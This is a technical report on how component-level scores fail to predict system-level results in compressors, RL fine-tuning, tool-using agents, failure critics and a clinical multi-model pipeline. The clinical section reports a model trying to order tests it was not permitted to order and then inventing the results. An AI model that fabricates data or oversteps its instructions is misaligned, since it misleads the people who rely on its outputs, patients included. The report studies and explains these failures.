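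Xu and colleagues suggest why it might. A compressor can reconstruct images most easily if their latents are far apart, because it is then less likely to mix them up. But a diffusion model makes new images partly by blending images from its training data, and the new latents often fall in the gaps between the old ones. If the compressor has not learned to decode latents in those gaps, the picture comes out malformed. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds the trade-off in newer compressors built on existing vision models, and gives a related explanation. The diffusion model makes errors of similar size in every direction, but the decoder, the half of the compressor that produces the picture, is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

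Xu and colleagues based a test called interpolated FID on their explanation. For each image, they find the image with the nearest latent, average the two latents and decode the result. They measure how far these decoded images are from real ones. Interpolated FID had a correlation of between 0.82 and 0.92 with generation FID. The test doesn't require training a diffusion model.

The reversal can also depend on which qualities the system score measures. In *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025), relaxing the requirement for accurate reconstruction improved a generator's scores on two automatic benchmarks. But the compressor with the best reconstruction produced sharper lighting and finer textures than one of the higher-scoring compressors. A company selling product photographs might care more about those qualities.

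### When a team can't afford every full run

A team with ten SFT checkpoints may be able to do only a few RL runs. Kang and colleagues suggest first dropping any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Sampling 256 answers per problem takes a lot of compute when the answers are long, but each of their RL runs took up to five days.

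To predict final scores as well as rankings, a team can run RL on a few checkpoints and fit a line relating their pass@64 before RL to their scores afterward. When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and epochs, a line fitted to three checkpoints explained 80% of the variation in the other checkpoints' final scores for Llama, but only 52% for Mistral. Both figures varied widely depending on which three checkpoints were used, so predictions from so few are rough.

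Another option is to train the next stage on several candidates, using little compute for each. In results from Yao and colleagues, the rankings of all eight compressors by the small and large diffusion models had a correlation of 0.90, including two compressors with a different kind of alignment. The same two compressors came top with both models, but in the opposite order. Small runs could therefore have ruled out the worst compressors, but not picked the best.

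Kang and colleagues warn that the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not end with the highest score, which makes shortening an RL run riskier than shrinking a diffusion model. The candidate checkpoints should also differ in more than their scores, so a sensible set would include the one with the best accuracy, the one with the best pass@64 and one from an earlier epoch.

Fine-tuning a base model usually takes far less compute than pretraining it, so a team can often fine-tune several saved checkpoints in full, including one from before the pretraining learning rate fell. The team should choose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, because a shared rate could make a longer-trained model look worse than it would with a rate chosen for it.

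## Changing how an agent selects and calls tools

Suppose the company wants its policy assistant to act as well as answer questions. An employee writes "Book next Friday off for me and let my manager know". The assistant, now an agent, has to look up the employee's record, check how much leave is left, book the day and send a message. Each step needs a different tool, and the company may have hundreds of tools. A team can change how the agent finds and calls them without retraining the language model, so this part is fairly easy to replace.

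### The steps of a tool call

Each step of a call has its own component scores. The system score is the share of requests that the agent completes.

| Step | What can go wrong | Typical component score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to call | The agent guesses the leave balance | Share of needed calls skipped, share of calls that were needless |
| Shortlist tools | The booking tool is missing from the list | Recall@k |
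| Choose from the shortlist | The agent picks the meeting-room booking tool | Choice accuracy |
| Fill in the arguments (the values a tool needs) | The agent enters the wrong Friday | Share of calls with correct arguments |
| Execute | The software rejects the call | Share of runs without a rejected call |
| Use the result | The agent reports a different balance from the one returned | Share of answers that use the returned value |

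A good score on one step of tool use is weak evidence of good scores on the others. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 language models 750 tasks that needed a tool, and made the tool's result differ from what the models probably remembered. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the call on 20.6% of these tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash on 24.9%. But Llama ignored the result on another 30.4%, and used the tool properly on only 47% of tasks, compared with 71% for GLM. A team that scored only whether a model called the tool would have picked Llama, the worse of the two.

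### Choice accuracy leaves out some requests

Agents need shortlists of tools because tool descriptions take up space in the prompt and similar tools are easy to confuse. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide how many of the top-ranked tools to show for each request. Its reward came from bits-over-random (BoR), a measure that gives more credit for including the right tool in a shorter list, because a shorter list is less likely to include it by chance.

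The program was tested on 120 requests, each with one right tool out of 370. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool from each shortlist.

| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Correct picks when it was on the list | Correct picks, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoR, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

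The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding: 0.769 × 0.931 = 0.716 and 0.842 × 0.871 = 0.733. The BoR shortlist has higher choice accuracy but a slightly lower score over all requests. The gap in that score is only two requests out of 120, so this counts as no transfer.

The reversal is clearer with the one-tool list. Choice accuracy is perfect because Claude has only one tool to pick, but Claude gets ten fewer requests right than with the five-tool list. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies that Claude got 14 requests right only with the five-tool list and four only with the one-tool list. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

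Choice accuracy counts only the requests for which the right tool made the shortlist, so changing the shortlist also changes which requests count. The BoR shortlist missed the right tool for some of the harder requests, so those didn't count. If the five-tool list had been scored on the same mix of easy and medium requests, its choice accuracy would have been about 89.6%, so the mix explains roughly 2.5 points of the six-point gap. Much of the rest may be a real benefit of having fewer wrong tools to choose from. A team can measure that benefit by comparing choice accuracy only on requests for which both shortlists include the right tool.

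### Finding every tool a request needs

Recall gives partial credit, which is misleading when a request needs several tools. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning a trip to Tokyo, which needs tools for flights, hotels, weather and currency. A retriever that scores each tool separately might return three flight tools and a hotel tool. Its recall is 50%, but the agent can't complete the request without the weather and currency tools.

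Completeness@k is a stricter score, the share of requests for which the first k tools include every one needed. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether completeness affects an agent's success on 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent got 16 tools from COLT, a retriever designed to find complete sets. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on two of the 39 for which it wasn't. When given exactly the right tools, it completed 26 of those 39, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain most of the gap.

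A large gain in recall may therefore be worth little. When Zhang split each request into parts and searched for tools for each part, recall@16 on AppWorld rose from 19% to 42%, but completeness@16 rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

Hong and colleagues compared retrievers by running each with the same agent on 600 requests from ToolBench, a large collection of real web services. GPT-4 and human judges decided whether the agent had fulfilled each request. HYSET, their own method, scores whole sets of tools.

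| Retriever | Recall@5 | Completeness@5 | Pass rate, GPT-4 | Pass rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| ToolLLaMA retriever | 68.9% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| COLT | 77.1% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| ToolRerank | 80.7% | 69.9% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| ToolGen | 81.4% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| HYSET (smaller version) | 84.8% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 66.2% |

COLT's recall is eight points higher than the ToolLLaMA retriever's, but its GPT-4 pass rate is half a point lower. Each pass rate has an error bar of about 0.7 points, so the higher recall didn't measurably raise the pass rate. The four retrievers in the middle of the table rank in exactly the opposite order by GPT-4 pass rate as by recall, which would happen by chance one time in 24. One possible reason is that the agent and the ToolLLaMA retriever come from the same project and may suit each other.

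Completeness ranks those four no better than recall does, even though it mattered so much on AppWorld. ToolBench may have more interchangeable tools, which would let an agent succeed without the exact tools on the answer key.

HYSET improves both the component scores and the pass rate, but the table's comparison favours it because it also learned from the agent's successes and failures. When Hong and colleagues gave ToolGen the same feedback, its recall rose to 83.1% and its GPT-4 pass rate to 66.9%, both still below HYSET's. The feedback helped the pass rate more than either component score. Removing it lowered HYSET's pass rate by 4.6 points, its recall by 2.6 and its completeness by half a point.

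*Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) also found that the agent design with higher recall had the higher pass rate. It compared agents that search for tools using the request itself with agents that write a plan and search for each step. On single-tool requests, searching first had higher recall (37% against 29%) and a higher pass rate (88% against 84%). On one set of multi-tool requests, planning first had higher recall (19% against 14%) and a higher pass rate (86% against 75%). All four differences are statistically significant. A team that tested mainly single-tool requests would therefore choose the wrong design for an agent that usually needs several tools.

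### Fetching too little from a tool

Once an agent has chosen a tool, it may also choose which parts of the response to request. In *SchemaRouter*, Cho (2026) built a system that does this for 19 databases and other sources, most of them scientific. A materials database, for example, might offer a compound's density, stiffness and magnetism as separate fields. The component score was field F1, which combines the precision and recall of the fetched fields.

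Cho compared two settings that chose the same tools for 110 questions. One fetched as few fields as possible, while the other added related fields in case the question needed them.

| Setting | Field F1 | Correct answers | Tokens of retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest fields | 0.75 | 56% | 188 |
| Related fields added | 0.59 | 71% | 227 |

Switching to the fewest fields would raise F1 by 0.16 but lose about 16 correct answers. This is a clear case of loss mismatch. F1 counts both unneeded and missing fields as errors, but an unneeded field uses only a few extra tokens, while a missing one can make the question impossible to answer.

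The 15-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, treating the two settings as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Cho ran each setting once, on simulated data, and used the same language model to write and grade the answers. Each field was a neatly labelled value, which is easier to ignore than a distracting passage of text. Extra fields might do more harm with a weaker model or messier data.

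### Rejected calls and recovery

An agent can also finish a job after making invalid calls. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. They compared several ways of controlling the agent, including these three.

| Agent | Runs without a rejected call | Tasks completed |
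|---|---|---|
| Decides each step as it goes | 69% | 61% |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| Follows a plan checked in advance | 94% | 94% |

Replacing the unchecked planner with the step-by-step agent would raise the share of clean runs by 22 points but cut the share of completed tasks by 33 points. The two agents' 95% intervals don't overlap on either measure, which makes this one of the best-supported reversals for tool calling, although the change affects more than the tool calls. Among tasks on which each agent had a call rejected, the unchecked planner still completed 88%, while the step-by-step agent completed none.

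Recovery rates have the same problem as choice accuracy. The agent with the checked plan recovered from none of its 12 failures, compared with 88%, but it had few failures and completed just as many tasks. On a separate set of airline and retail tasks, checking the plan brought no consistent benefit.

Valid calls usually help, other things being equal. *ReTool-Video* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, found that accuracy correlated more closely with the share of tool calls that succeeded than with the number of calls. But a valid call can still be wrong. If the leave agent books the wrong Friday, the software accepts the booking, and that mistake matters more than a rejected call that the agent then corrects.

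Tests of single calls often give the model a correct record of the earlier steps, which hides how its own mistakes would affect later calls. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave five open models of different sizes chains of calls in which each depended on the previous result. In six-step chains, Llama-3.1-8B got 57% of calls right with a correct record and 18% when it had to build on its own earlier calls.

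Most of this drop comes from the scoring. After a model made one mistake, the reference answers for its later calls depended on numbers it was never given, so it had almost no chance of matching them. Across all the models, none of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. When the researchers instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model actually had, Llama's accuracy was about 15% lower after an error than before one.

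### Needless calls

A test in which every task needs a tool can't detect an agent that also calls tools when it doesn't need them. Soni therefore included 250 tasks that needed no tool. Llama-3.1-70B called one on 78% of them, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Training that rewards tool calls might cause the unneeded calls, but Soni compared finished models, which differ in many other ways. Testing this explanation would require training the same model with and without such rewards.

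Trying to reduce needless calls can also make an agent worse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. On tasks of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B made 0.86 fewer calls per task, but its accuracy fell by 20.7 points because it also skipped calls it needed. With the same prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 0.41 fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 2 points.

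Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. It described tool calls but almost never made a valid one. Sun and colleagues got better results with a more selective method. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, and used the prediction to start the model's reply. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

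Even a correct tool can lower accuracy if the model uses the result badly. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), tools that returned the answer to chemistry questions raised accuracy by 23 to 56 points. For questions about tables and mathematics, models still had to combine the values returned, and most did worse than when they reasoned without tools.

### Errors in the benchmarks

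A measured loss may also come from how the benchmark scores runs. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records of 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Runs checked | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 13.5% |
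| BFCL v4 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly said $708, but the benchmark failed it for not giving $1,628, a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the request to a human without processing either return. It passed the task because the database hadn't changed and the benchmark didn't check for the returns.

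Wrong verdicts can hide real improvements. If a benchmark misjudges 20% of successes and 20% of failures, a true gain of ten points shows up as six. Wrong verdicts can also create false reversals, for example if a new tool selector leads the agent to complete tasks in ways that the answer key doesn't allow. Vaghasiya and colleagues have an interest in the result because they present their own benchmark, and they tested only one agent on each of the four. But readers can check the flight example with simple arithmetic.

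They also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 expected if each task independently had a 69% chance of success. Both the agent's behaviour and the language model's grading of it vary between runs. Two single runs would typically differ by seven or eight points even if nothing had changed, which is more than many of the gains reported for new components.

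Many studies don't report enough to judge whether a difference is real. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) examined 33 comparisons of complete tasks, and only 14 included an interval or significance test for the difference itself.

### Before changing the tool selector

The company should collect real staff requests and record which tools each one needs, including some requests that need several tools and some that need none. It should run the same agent on all of them with the old selector and again with the new one, and count how many requests the agent completes with each. Several runs per request are better than one, because the agent may succeed on one run and fail on another.

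If the new selector doesn't help, the company can test the agent with exactly the right tools for each request, as Zhang did. A better shortlist won't fix the requests that still fail, because their problem is later in the process. The company can also try showing the agent every tool, if the descriptions fit in the prompt. Showing all 456 of AppWorld's tools was possible, but it took about 65,000 tokens, which would add to the cost of every step.

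Someone should read the records of requests whose outcome changed, to check whether the agent did better or worse or was graded wrongly. The company should also count needless calls and wrong actions separately, because an agent that does nothing and one that books the wrong day and messages the manager both count as failures in a single completion rate. These tests should use copies of the booking and messaging systems, so that a bad selector can't book real leave.

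## Adding a critic that predicts failure

A team whose agent sometimes books the wrong Friday could try to catch the mistake during the run by adding a critic, a second model that reads the record so far and estimates the chance that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software intervenes, for example by warning the agent, undoing its last step or handing the job to a person.

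The usual component score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The system score is still the share of tasks completed.

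### Undoing a step or adding a warning

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Intervention Paradox* whether a critic with a high AUROC makes agents more successful. As the critic, they trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

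When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per task. The rollback version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The warning version left the action in place but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider.

### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed (a recovery) or spoil one that would have succeeded (a disruption). To count both, a team runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the critic. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that succeed with it, and *d* the share of the original successes that fail with it. Recoveries then make up *p*·*r* of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

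change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

The change is positive when *p*·*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Moving the *p* terms to one side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the critic helps only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed on 42 without the critic. With the critic, it got 7 of those 42 right but failed on 11 of the other 58. These counts give *r* = 0.17, *d* = 0.19 and a threshold of 0.53. The failure rate of 0.42 is below the threshold, and the agent got four fewer questions right with the critic.

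The critic looked more useful in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores where Qwen usually fails. The pilot gave *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. Since *p* is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, the critic should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The formula necessarily matches the pilot's measured gain of 4.7 points because its rates came from the same runs, so the match is not evidence for the formula. It makes a prediction only when a team applies the rates to new tasks. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen's failure rate was 94%. At that rate, the pilot's *r* and *d* imply a gain of about eight points, but rollback gained only one or two. The pilot's rates gave the right direction but too large a gain, probably because so few of its runs succeeded that *d* was very uncertain.

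Some recoveries and disruptions would happen without a critic, because an agent's results vary between runs. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that always keeping the better of two runs would raise Qwen's HotPotQA score from 57% to 68%. If both are ordinary runs, then out of every 100 questions, running Qwen again would correct about 11 wrong answers and replace about 11 right answers with wrong ones.

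### Results for three agents

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The researchers tried rollback and warnings, each with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities. The last two columns give the best and worst results from these four versions.

| Test | Agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
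| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

On HotPotQA, the critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points even in the best version, while GLM's score stayed about the same. MiniMax received almost three interventions per question, close to the limit, although it would have answered most of the questions correctly without them. The share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

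The researchers traced the disruptions to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one example, Qwen had correctly identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic raised an alarm, so Qwen started a search, which set off another alarm. Qwen ran out of steps without giving its original answer.

The smaller differences are much less certain. With 30 tasks and three runs of each, the GAIA test could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so Qwen's and GLM's losses on it may be partly due to chance. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.014) but close to the smallest change that test could detect.

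The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions also conflict with its success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper counts 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM. That would be a clear gain, but no version raised GLM's score on either test. The success rates are safer to rely on because the paper reports most of them run by run.

### Whether a more accurate critic would help

These results don't meet this report's definition of a reversal, because the researchers compared having a critic with having none, so no component score went up. The critic was also least accurate on runs by MiniMax, the agent that lost the most, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.97 for GLM and 0.98 for Qwen.

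Vasudev and colleagues also trained larger critics, with 14 billion parameters, but the best had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly below the small critic's. They blame the limited variety of the training data. They used only the small critic to intervene, so no experiment changed the critic's accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

The closest thing to such a test suggests that accuracy helps. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% when the software intervened equally often but at random. The researchers also estimated that with a perfect critic, which would trigger rollback only in runs that were going to fail, Qwen would score 64.7%, GLM 75.0% and MiniMax 68.0%.

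A perfect critic causes no disruptions, so *d* is zero and the gain is *p*·*r*. For MiniMax, this would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of four. That difference comes entirely from avoiding false alarms, although the researchers call critic accuracy a secondary factor. Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a high AUROC is not enough to decide whether to install a critic. Even a perfect critic adds little if the agent rarely recovers after an alarm.

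### Hard tasks and failing runs

A critic can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten runs the same risk.

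An ordinary AUROC compares pairs of runs, and in the larger collections studied, more than 99.9% of those pairs involve different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only past failure rates scored 0.945 overall on one collection but 0.50 within tasks. Critics that read the run scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks during the first few steps. Their scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents.

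The researchers also replayed recorded runs to see when it is worthwhile to stop a run early and use the computing budget elsewhere. On one collection of runs, a critic needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for this to be worthwhile, depending on the budget. They did not test the critic from *The Intervention Paradox*, and warning might require less accuracy than stopping a run. But that critic's 0.94 may have the same weakness, because its 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks.

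### Predicting failure and choosing a useful response

The value of an alarm also depends on what the system does after it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a failure monitor to stop and restart a coding agent. The agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without the monitor, 66.8% when restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when it could reuse its earlier edits after a restart.

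In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) separated the response to an alarm from its timing. They studied tools that fail silently, for example by returning a negative price in the expected format. Their monitor checks each result against patterns from normal runs. If something looks wrong, it adds a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. In tests with deliberately inserted faults, four models completed 28.1% of tasks with the monitor and 10.9% without it.

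To test whether the timing of a warning matters, the researchers gave agents the same general warning and tool list either at the suspicious result or, as a placebo, at the next normal one. Warning agents at the suspicious result raised the completion rate by only 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). The test had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 18 points or more, so timing may still matter. The tool list made a clearer difference. When agents received a warning with every result, they completed 43 of 114 runs with the list and 30 without it, compared with 29 when they received no warnings.

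The same study compared two detectors in a complete system, which is rare. In separate checks, a simple detector had caught 55% of faults and raised false alarms on 18% of normal results, while a learned detector had caught about 80% of faults with 1.4% false alarms. Agents completed 21 of 80 tasks with the simple detector and 25 with the learned one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The better detection scores therefore did not clearly lead to more completed tasks. However, every task contained a fault, so the test gave little weight to the learned detector's main advantage, its low false alarm rate. The learned detector's notes also offered more tools, and Zhang and Chang point out that nobody has compared the detectors at an equal number of warnings.

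Specific advice can help coding agents too, if it is correct. *RIPPLE* (2026) compared different critiques inserted at the same point in a run. A full diagnosis raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, and a generic critique raised it by 2.2. A critique that pointed the agent in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2.

Good advice can help even agents that already succeed often. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic that can stay silent and that checks its advice against the evidence before sending it. It raised one agent's average success rate on 100 coding tasks from 75.3% to 79.3%, and four other critics also raised the average. When an agent fails 25% of the time, a critic helps only if *r* is more than three times *d*, and the simple warnings above fell far short of that. The *Opera* critic was a different model from the agent, so some of the gain may come from that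 model's knowledge of programming.

A team could train the critic to predict whether intervening will help, because a failure score alone doesn't show whether an expert could still finish the task. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and tried continuing, quitting and handing the task to an expert. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46%, and quitting was best in 48% because even the expert could no longer finish the task.

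They then trained the same kind of model on the same information to predict the value of the handover instead of failure. This cut the average shortfall relative to the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09. Calibrating the failure probabilities did not help, because calibration changes the probabilities but not which states look riskier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the extreme case of a predictor that always reports the average success rate, which is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one run from another.

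In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller triggered by failure risk handed 48% of tasks to the expert, GPT-5.4, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. It may have done better partly by quitting at better times. Offline gains on maths and factual questions were small.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found a smaller benefit in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, this time from deciding when an agent should look at its surroundings again. Their controller, which predicts success with and without the extra look, raised completion by 3.0 points. A controller that only detected errors, and intervened about as often, raised it by 2.0 points. The one-point difference could be due to chance.

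### A 50-task pilot before installing a critic

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. For the leave-booking agent, it could work like this:

1. Run the agent on real requests, again using copies of the company's systems, once without the critic and once with the exact intervention planned for use.
2. Count the failures without the critic, the recoveries and the disruptions, then calculate *p*, *r*, *d* and the threshold.
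3. Run the agent a second time without the critic, to see how many outcomes change anyway.
4. Install the critic only if *p* is above the threshold by a safe margin. If there are many disruptions, try blocking alarms during the first two steps and repeat the pilot.

A pilot this small can reveal a large drop like MiniMax's but can't confirm a small gain. If the agent fails on 20% of requests, 50 tasks will include only about ten failures for estimating *r*. Four recoveries and two disruptions would show up as a four-point gain, but a split like that often happens by chance. The company should also repeat the pilot if it changes the agent or the kind of request, since both rates may change.

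When *d* is greater than *r*, the threshold is above 50%, and the researchers suggest letting the agent finish several runs and choosing the best (best-of-N). If the better of two runs were always chosen, the HotPotQA scores would be 68% for Qwen, 77% for GLM and 75% for MiniMax, all higher than with a perfect critic. When only one of the two runs had succeeded, the actual critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM but only 2 of 8 for Qwen.

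Choosing among finished runs works best when a program can check the results, as with code that has tests. It at least doubles the computation, and the runs must not have lasting effects. The leave-booking agent would have to complete both runs on copies of the company's systems, then carry out only the chosen one on the real systems.

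## Combining parts that each passed their own tests

A team building a new system often has to choose all its parts at once. An obvious method is to test several models on each job and assign the job to the model that scores best. In a study of medical diagnosis, this method produced one of the least accurate systems tested. Safety tests can mislead in a similar way, because models that behave well alone may behave badly once they have documents, teammates or a long task.

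### The best model for each medical task

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks:

- **Gathering.** A model orders examinations, laboratory tests and scans, and gets the results from the patient's record.
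- **Interpretation.** A model labels each laboratory value as high, normal or low.
- **Diagnosis.** A model ranks the diseases that the patient might have.

The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, then had eight models each do the whole job alone on 1,190 cases and scored every model on each task. GPT-4o scored highest at gathering, GPT-4.1 at interpretation (85.4% of values correct) and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis (78.0%). The researchers combined these three models and tested the combination, 25 other combinations and the eight single models on the remaining 1,190 cases.

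The system built from the winning components diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The best combination, in which Gemini Flash gathered and interpreted and GPT-4o diagnosed, reached 77.4%, which is 9.7 points higher (95% interval 7.1 to 12.4). Only two of the 25 other combinations did worse than the system built from the winning components.

The 77.4% is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test cases to identify that system as the best. A fairer comparison is Gemini Flash working alone, which a team could have picked because it had the highest accuracy on the first 1,190 cases. It scored 75.6% on the test cases, still eight points above the combined system.

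### Where the information was lost

Bedi and colleagues compared the failures of the combined system with those of the best combination. In the combined system, GPT-4o sometimes stopped ordering tests too early. It missed essential information, especially scans for patients with pancreatitis, in 84 cases (7.1%), compared with 23 (1.9%) for the best combination. Gemini Flash then had to diagnose from an incomplete file. Its instructions did not allow it to order tests, but in 165 cases (13.9%) it tried to and then made up the results. The best combination made up results in five cases.

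The combined system misdiagnosed 174 patients whom the best combination diagnosed correctly. It made up results for 81 of them and gathered too little information for another 63. The overall totals imply that it correctly diagnosed about 58 patients whom the best combination got wrong.

The tests of single models could not have revealed this problem. Each model had diagnosed patients from information it had gathered itself, so the diagnosis score didn't measure how Gemini Flash handles another model's incomplete file. In the combined system, where GPT-4o only gathered information, it also ordered fewer laboratory tests, averaging 1.7 per patient on the test cases compared with 3.0 when it worked alone.

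### A poor score or a poor match

Bedi and colleagues mainly blame incompatibility between the models. They suggest that information gets lost between models with different "communication styles", which would be a form of the compatibility error described earlier. Combinations of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.8% for those that used one model twice.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-4o also did the gathering in four of the six systems that each used three different models, and the other two were the most accurate of the six, at 73.2% and 72.8%. The low median may therefore be due more to GPT-4o's gathering than to mixing models.

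The score used to select GPT-4o is a more likely cause. The researchers divided each model's coverage, the share of guideline-recommended examinations and kinds of test that it ordered, by its average number of tests per patient. A model could therefore get a high score by ordering very little, so they also required coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o's coverage was 0.64 on the first set of cases but only 0.46 in the combined system, which would have disqualified it. Across all 34 systems, the score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

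The paper's full results include six systems that differ only in the gatherer, with GPT-4o doing the other two tasks. The ratio comes from the first set of cases, and the other columns come from the test cases.

| Gatherer | Coverage-to-test ratio | Coverage in the system | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.107 | 0.46 | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.097 | 0.80 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.091 | 0.71 | 77.3% |
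| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.81 | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.082 | 0.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.082 | 0.60 | 69.3% |

GPT-4o has the best ratio and the second-worst accuracy. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o raises the component score from 0.088 to 0.107 but lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. The same replacement lowers accuracy by 5.1 points when GPT-4.1 interprets and Gemini Flash diagnoses, as in the combined system. Coverage alone follows accuracy much more closely than the ratio does, although six gatherers are too few to show that it is a reliable guide.

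The choice of interpreter made little difference. GPT-4.1 had scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o, 85.4% to 84.2%, and systems that differed only in the interpreter were at most 1.7 points apart in accuracy.

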